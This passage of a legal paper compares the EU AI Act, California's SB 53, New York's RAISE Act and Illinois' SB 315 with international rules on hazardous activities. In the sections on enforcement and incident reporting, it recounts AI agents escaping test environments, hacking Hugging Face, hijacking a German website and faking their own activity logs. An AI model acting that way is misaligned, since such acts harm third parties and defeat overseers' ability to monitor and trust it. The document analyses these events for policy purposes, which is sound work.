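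Unlike the international definition of risk, the EU's classification can depend on how a model compares with others. The Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change as the most advanced models improve, so a model could lose the classification because competitors had overtaken it, even if it could still do everything that had made it dangerous. Under the Prevention Articles, a hazardous activity remains hazardous even if somebody else does something more hazardous. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the guidelines, suggests a partial justification for the changing level, which is that society may adapt to more advanced AI. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, since defenders can repair the weaknesses that a model finds, but less plausible for help with biological weapons.

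### What the provider must then do

Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; document and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. These duties still apply if the provider releases the weights for anyone to download, though recital 112 notes that compliance may then be harder.

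The guidelines interpret "serious incident" fairly broadly, to include major security breaches and cases in which someone steals the model's parameters or the model copies them out itself. Providers must assess risk throughout the model's life, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. Together these duties resemble the continuing due diligence of the Prevention Articles more closely than the short notice to the Commission does. But an environmental assessment comes before a government decides whether to allow an activity, while the Act requires the provider to assess the risks of a project it has already chosen to pursue.

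Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. According to the guidelines, companies in this position may receive more requests for information.

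### Does the Act reach training?

Read literally, the Act would not require developers to report a model that is still in training. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* page, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, so a model in training would not yet count as one. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

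That would leave the words "will be met" in Article 52 with very little to cover. They could still apply to a model already on sale that its developer continues to train. But recital 112 says the notice is useful because it lets the AI Office anticipate models coming to the market, which only makes sense if the notice can be given before the models are released.

In its questions and answers, the European Commission treats the exclusion as a general rule but says that some duties still apply during development if the developer intends to place the model on the market. The Commission can cite Article 55, which names development as a possible source of systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of "the large pre-training run", the main run that gives the model its general abilities, and the duty to assess and mitigate risk applies from then on. Small experimental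 runs before it are not covered. I find this hard to fault as a reading of the Act as a whole, but it is the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

The duty to notify the Commission depends on whether the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. If two developers carry out identical training runs in neighbouring buildings and only one intends to sell its model in Europe, only that developer has to notify the Commission, even though both runs create the same danger to people nearby. If the other developer later decides to sell its model in Europe, its duties begin then.

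A model trained in the EU but never offered there would therefore usually fall outside the notification duty. Suppose a company trains a model in Marseille, moves the weights to Brazil and sells access only to Brazilians. It has not placed the model on the Union market, so it is not a "provider" under the Act. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model abroad must clearly and unequivocally exclude the model's distribution and use in the Union to stay outside the rules. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the provider.

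Internal use may be an exception. According to the Commission's questions and answers, a developer that builds its own model into an AI system and puts the system into service has generally placed the model on the market. Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses, but not if the model has systemic risk. A laboratory in Paris that ran such a model only for its own staff might therefore have to comply. This would be the closest the Act comes to regulating a dangerous activity because of where it takes place. It still concerns the use of a finished model, however, and the guidelines' example of internal use is narrower, covering processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union.

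A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Dublin must comply with the Act, and must appoint a representative in the Union before selling that access. This largely reverses the approach of the Prevention Articles, because the Act protects people in the Union from models that mostly come from elsewhere.

### Whose harm counts

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it arises from general-purpose models' high-impact capabilities in particular and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

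The listed harms count only if they have an impact on the Union market, but the victims need not be European. If a model helped someone start an epidemic in South America, the risk would almost certainly qualify, because the disease or its economic effects would reach Europe. A blackout confined to Nairobi probably would not qualify, however many people died. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level".

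Incident reporting may be an exception. The guidelines adopt the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems. It covers death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not specify where the harm must occur. A provider could arguably have to report the Nairobi blackout. But a report to Brussels would not necessarily reach Kenya, so it would not be the state-to-state notification that the Prevention Articles require.

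The risks that concern the Commission overlap with those in the American order. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people and violations of their fundamental rights. Some of these could have physical consequences across a border. Manipulation and violations of rights mostly fall outside the Prevention Articles, so "systemic risk" covers more kinds of harm than the international concept, though it covers a narrower set of victims.

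The Act's legal basis also concerns the EU's internal affairs. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and for the AI Act it relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonize national laws for the internal market, and on Article 16, which concerns personal data. As with the Defense Production Act, the choice of legal basis does not establish the lawmakers' motives, but they could easily have included a recital about harm to other countries. Recital 110 does refer to international approaches that have identified risks such as weapons development and loss of control, but it treats them as a source of expertise on the dangers, not of legal duties.

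### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to take measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

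A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before these powers did. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, a different part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. The threshold for models was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so without a new act of the legislature.

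Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Press reports on the first months of enforcement focus on the Commission's questions to companies and mention neither a published list nor a number of notices. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how often developers have notified the Commission.

The Commission sent its questions to companies in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he is probably closer to the events. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market.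 Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, so much of this first use of the powers was about copyright.

The two accounts also differ on the requests' legal force. Mondaq calls them legally binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq also explains that companies do not have to answer a simple request about an AI system but can be fined for a misleading answer. Neither account makes clear whether the same is true for models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

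Safety incidents seem to have prompted at least some of the requests. In July, agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a test. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, links the requests to models that had escaped their test environments. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. In October it was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article adds that a request does not mean the Commission has found an infringement.

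These incidents happened before or outside any sale to Europeans, so the requests suggest that the Commission is interested in what developers do with models internally. The requests, which are only a few months old, are better evidence of practice than the single American survey of 2024 because they rest on a law that is still in force and that the Commission can enforce with fines.

### One regulation and 27 states

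The EU is not a state, but under the International Law Commission's conclusions its practice can contribute to custom, most clearly where it exercises exclusive powers in place of its members. If its practice did not count, states that act together would have less influence on custom than states that act alone.

The AI Act fits this category imperfectly. Power over the internal market is shared, so member states may also legislate where the Union has not. Only the Commission's power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models is exclusive, and that exclusivity comes from the Act itself. But the commentary also leaves room for non-exclusive powers that work like those of a state. The power to fine a company or recall its product is one of these, so the Act should count as practice on either view.

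How much weight the Act should carry is harder to decide. It seems fairest to treat it as a single practice backed by 27 states, which counts for more than one country's law but much less than 27 independent laws. The states' ministers helped to adopt the Act and it applies throughout their territory, but the states made one decision together, for one set of reasons. Counting it as 27 separate practices would therefore overstate how widespread the practice is. The states also now follow the Act because EU law obliges them to, so their compliance does not show whether each of them believes that custom requires it.

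The EU is also not very representative of the states that host frontier training. Germany's digital minister acknowledged on 1 December 2026 that Europe has to catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The Act is therefore mostly evidence of what states do when others build the models. At the same meeting, Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement on AI safety. He presented the agreement as something new, but this does not prove that he thought no duties existed, because states sometimes negotiate treaties to write down duties they already have.

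### The five questions

The trigger is either a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, used as a proxy for frontier capabilities, or a designation by the Commission. Both are closer to a finding of risk than a bare size limit would be, because the provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk that the threshold creates, and the Commission can look beyond compute when it designates a model. The rules cover a model from the start of its main training run, but only if the developer intends to place it on the Union market.

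The developer can start training without waiting for a reply, and can sell the model without the Commission's approval. Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026) reports, however, that on 1 December Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said providers may not continue to develop, market or use their models if the systemic risk is unacceptable. If the Commission enforced this against a training run, the Act would come close to the Prevention Articles' requirement that a state end an activity whose operator breaks the terms. But the strongest measures etailment lists are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which all concern its availability. Even a power to stop training would differ from a requirement to get permission before starting.

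Harm counts under the Act only if it affects the Union market, so harm abroad is included only when its effects reach Europe. The EU justified the Act on the grounds of a functioning internal market, innovation, and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and did not cite a duty to other countries. The Act therefore supports the hazardous-activity reading mainly by showing that a large group of states considers advanced models dangerous enough to monitor from the start of training. It does not show that these states feel obliged to do so for the sake of other countries.

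## California: disclosure and incident reports under SB 53

The EU mostly regulates models developed elsewhere, many of them by companies in California. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. The Prevention Articles place duties on the state where a hazardous activity takes place, so a law from where models are developed could be better evidence of international law than one from where they are only used. Governor Gavin Newsom signed such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

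### Models, developers and catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The imaginary model described earlier, at 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is under the threshold. If its developer used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for later training, the total of 1.05 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model.

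Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to these companies. Two companies could carry out identical training runs, and only the one above the revenue threshold would have to publish a safety framework. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. A chemical plant is equally hazardous whatever its owner's revenue, so the threshold has more to do with which companies can afford the paperwork than with danger. The definitions don't mention where the training takes place.

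The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is much closer to international law. It means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

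- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition explicitly covers risks from development, and it applies wherever the victims live. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, requires an effect on the Union market. But California's harm threshold is far higher than the "significant" harm of the Prevention Articles, and the word "material" may exclude some of the very unlikely disasters that the ILC includes. The Act also counts damage to intangible property, so a billion-dollar theft of digital assets might qualify even without physical consequences.

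### What developers must do before release

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the review of risks before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the possibility that a model used internally will get around human oversight. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

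Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and describe how far outside evaluators took part. In addition, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

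Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
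2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold for a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

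The framework, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports can all concern an unreleased model. However, unlike the federal duty of 2023 and the EU's AI Act, SB 53 does not require a developer to give notice that it is training a model or plans to. It also does not require permission to train or release one.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before training, install shutdown mechanisms, assess risks and submit to outside audits. It would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. It also covered companies that supply computing power.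 Developers would have had to take precautions before training began, as the Prevention Articles provide. But the bill would not have required a license, since a developer with its protocol in place could have started training without the board's approval.

According to the floor analysis, Newsom acknowledged the urgency but argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) describes another objection, that the bill targeted all large models regardless of risk instead of high-risk models of all sizes.

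That objection is a problem for using a compute threshold as evidence of a hazardous activity, because it implies that size does not show danger. Yet Newsom then signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold. The two decisions are consistent if he considered size a good enough reason to ask a company for information but too crude a reason to restrain it. On that view, a training run above 10^26 FLOP is worth monitoring, but crossing the threshold does not establish that it is hazardous.

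### The first year

Little is public about what companies have filed. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but does not give the number submitted. The Act exempts both from California's public records law, and the first anonymized report on incidents is not due until 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the news site Mission Local.

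*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) calls the law "a critical first step" meant to produce evidence for later policy. Ziosi was one of twelve co-authors of this Carnegie Endowment study, and Scott Singer was the lead writer. The study treats some basic choices as part of implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. Its support for the approach is unsurprising, because another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert report on which the legislature based SB 53. For the same reason, its admission that California still needs to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents deserves more weight.

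OpenAI's agents exposed this gap in July 2026, when they broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Because nobody had died or been injured, it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, deception. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert monitoring. The test was about hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably does not apply. Snow's conclusion then depends on whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is open to reasonable disagreement. The legal research institute LawAI writes, more cautiously than Snow, that state reporting laws "arguably" did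 not apply and would have required very little information if they had.

SB 53 did not cover an earlier incident either. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to autonomous agents that hijacked a German website in May. The harm was probably too minor to count as significant under the Prevention Articles. But it occurred in another country and apparently came from a Californian company's models, and the Act did not require the company to report it to California or Germany.

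Enforcement has also been limited. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, apparently relying on law older than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models". He also called the attack "entirely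 foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The ILC similarly assesses risk by what an informed observer ought to have known. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Courts have long applied the doctrine of public nuisance to things like smoke and polluted water, so Bonta's lawsuit treats AI development as a hazardous activity more plainly than SB 53 does. But the lawsuit's claim is so far only an allegation, and it concerns danger to the public under state law.

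Newsom's administration now wants stronger legislation. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. State officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. A power to cap a type of AI development would be much closer to the Prevention Articles than anything in SB 53. But none of this was yet law, because legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December 2026.

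### References to harm abroad

SB 53 opens with sixteen findings about benefits for Californians, transparency and public safety. None of them mentions harm in other countries or a duty under international law. The Act does refer to "international standards", but these are technical standards that a company may build into its framework.

The Senate floor analysis goes a little further. It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, on risks with "far-reaching consequences for the state and beyond", which could refer to other US states or to foreign countries. In a passage on whistleblowers, the analysis warns that dangerous development practices could affect "millions, if not billions, of people". Since the United States has fewer than 400 million inhabitants, most of those billions would have to live abroad. The analysis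 thus evidently recognizes that frontier AI could harm foreigners, but it uses the point to argue for protecting employees who speak up and does not suggest that California owes foreigners anything.

The expert report, as quoted by Jackson, does mention states' "fundamental obligation to their citizens to keep them safe", but that kind of duty explains a domestic safety law without international law. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom claimed influence on AI policy "beyond our borders", meaning California's, especially without a comprehensive federal framework.

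### Can California's law be American practice?

The case for counting SB 53 as American state practice starts with the ILC's conclusions on custom. Conclusion 5 defines state practice as the conduct of the state in its executive, legislative, judicial or other functions. Its commentary uses the same test as Article 4 of the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which treats the conduct of any central or territorial state organ as an act of the state. According to the commentary to Article 4, this includes the units of a federation, even where the federal parliament cannot compel them to meet the country's international obligations. The International Court of Justice applied the same idea in LaGrand in 1999, when it stated that the governor of Arizona had to act in conformity with the international undertakings of the United States. California's legislature is therefore an organ of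 the United States, and its statutes are American practice.

Article 4 concerns responsibility for wrongs and would not by itself show that a federal unit can help to make international law on the federation's behalf, but the ILC deliberately adopted the same test for custom. A federal unit's practice still usually counts for less than the central government's, and the ILC's commentary adds that the executive branch is often the most relevant internationally.

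American constitutional law supports the same conclusion. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because it interfered with the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Like SB 53, that law required disclosure, but it concerned a matter the president was already negotiating with other governments.

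CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and California has resisted federal efforts to override state laws. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, lets Cal OES accept compliance with a comparable federal reporting rule, and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

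SB 53 therefore seems to count as American practice, but as a small and contested part of it. Acceptance as law is harder to establish. The ILC's examples of evidence for it begin with public statements made "on behalf of States". Even if Newsom had declared that custom required him to sign SB 53, he would not have been speaking on behalf of the United States.

### The five questions

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that set these thresholds, taking into account thresholds in federal law and international standards. The Act regulates companies and what they disclose about their models, including unreleased ones, but it does not require developers to give notice of a training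 run or to get permission to train or release a model.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers victims anywhere, although the legislature did not mention foreigners. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The Act does not provide for sending them to foreign governments, so another country would probably depend on the federal government for a warning. The legislature said it passed the Act to create more transparency about risks to public safety, and Newsom has presented California's AI laws as a response to the lack of federal action.

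## New York and Illinois: registration and audits

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have barred Californian developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December. Three months later she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one based largely on SB 53. New York also added a register of large developers, which California lacks. Illinois passed a third law in 2026, SB 315, which requires annual audits.

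### The ban of December 2025

The first version of New York's act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. This covered models that the EU's guidelines can miss, because the guidelines don't count the larger model's training compute toward a distilled model's total.

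The Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human had done it. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order the company to stop.

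"Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model but not training, developing or evaluating it. A company could train an extremely dangerous model without breaking the ban, as long as it did not use the model or offer it to others. It did not need permission to deploy a model. It would judge the risk itself, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgment in court. The ban did not amount to the prior authorization that the Prevention Articles require, but unlike the federal reporting duty of 2023 and SB 53, it made deployment unlawful because of the danger alone.

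The bill also addressed misuse, which makes the physical test in the Prevention Articles awkward to apply to AI. If another person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The ILC's commentary excludes weapons that someone may later decide to use in a war, but the bill would have covered some comparable cases.

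Before passing the bill, the legislature dropped a duty that applied to training. An earlier print, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required companies about to train a model that would make them large developers to first write a safety protocol and send a copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. That print also required annual independent audits, and its definition of critical harm covered a model's "creation" as well as its use, storage and release. The version Hochul signed contains none of this, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an audit among the law's requirements.

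### The amendment of March 2026

Hochul signed the first version only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the changes came after pressure from the technology industry clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

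The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. The original text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which the law firm Alston & Bird calculated as 19 March. The ban on dangerous deployments may therefore have been legally in force for eight days, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

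The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that omits the ban. The closest provision to the ban, taken from SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that promised in its framework to hold back dangerous models could pay a penalty for releasing one, but it writes the promise itself and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. The new article also drops the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

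New York enacted a ban on deploying models that were too dangerous, then removed it. This is the clearest case among the American laws of a legislature stepping back from treating a model as hazardous. In the new text's findings, the legislature still expressed concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" unless companies develop it carefully. It also called for "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which resembles the due diligence of the Prevention Articles, except that developers, rather than the state, have to take the care.

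In some respects the amended law describes the danger more broadly than the original did. Its definition of catastrophic risk, taken from California's law, includes risks from developing a model and starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the definition no longer requires harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The law also applies to a company that has only started to train its first frontier model, whereas the original applied only to companies that had already trained one. The legislature thus took a wider view of the risk while requiring less to be done about it. It could defend the remaining duties as monitoring, but a legislature that believed it was legally obliged to prevent such harm would have struggled to explain why it dropped its only direct rule against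 it.

The amendment also replaced the compute-spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing is therefore not a large developer, however much it spends on training, and does not have to register or publish a framework. It must still report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to it because the clause covers only large developers.

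### What New York's register contains

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such territorial limit. The New York law covers a model trained in a Buffalo data centre even if its developer never sells it. This makes it closer to the Prevention Articles than the EU's rule, which depends on whether the developer intends to sell in Europe. But the New York law also covers models trained in Texas and sold in New York, so it does not focus on where training takes place.

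Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* provides that no large developer "may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also have paid its share of the regulator's costs. Because the prohibition includes development, it covers training as well. On its own, this provision looks like a licensing rule.

The required contents of New York's statement make it look much more like a business register. The company must give its names, its main address and New York offices, its significant owners and three contact people. For a privately held company, significant owners are those who hold at least 5% or have done so in the past five years. Section 1428 does not require the company to report how many models it has, the compute used to train them or any planned training run. The company must renew the statement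 every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. Between filings, it could start new training runs without informing the state. The section also gives officials no express power to reject a complete statement because they consider a model too dangerous.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. Over a year, the daily penalty totals $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that has to register. Wiley's summary suggests that the Attorney General could also seek the general penalty of up to $1 million. Either way, a large company could easily afford to disregard the prohibition, though it would probably want to avoid the publicity.

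The register could become more informative. The statement must include all information that the regulator requires, and the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amendment, shows that the regulator may consider additional reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after incidents and copies of safety frameworks. A rule requiring companies to report planned training runs would go further than these examples, but might be possible without a new statute. It would give New York a notification duty similar to the federal one of 2023.

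### Incident reports and the new regulator

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. California allows 15 days. New York has the same 24-hour deadline for imminent danger as SB 53 and also requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but a large developer in New York needs the regulator's agreement to submit those summaries on a different schedule.

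The shorter deadline applies only to reportable incidents. The amended law uses California's four kinds of incident, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have been reportable in New York either. The original law would probably have been more useful in this case, because it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

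New York's regulator may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which the law does not define. California's law names only American recipients. New York's regulator could perhaps use this power to warn the government of Canada, which borders the state, about an incident. But the law leaves that decision to officials, whereas the Prevention Articles would require the United States to notify any country an activity might harm.

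The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large developers must register by 1 January. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, a spokesperson would not say how the state would act against companies that failed to register. Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These preparations are administrative practice of a sort, but in December 2026 the state could not yet enforce the duties themselves.

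### Illinois and the annual audit

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that SB 315 had passed the Illinois legislature with bipartisan support by 29 May 2026. By July it had become law as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the act's scope and substance are very similar to those of the California and New York laws, with the prominent exception of audits. Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology vendor, gives the same 72-hour reporting deadline and maximum penalties as in New York. Developers send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

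Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act regulates the auditor's competence, the auditor's conflicts of interest and the publication of the report. Carahsoft adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state. The Act also requires an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns inside the company.

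The audit tests compliance with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This improves on taking the company's word for it. For example, if a framework promises to test each model for its ability to help with biological weapons, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and followed its own rules on the results.

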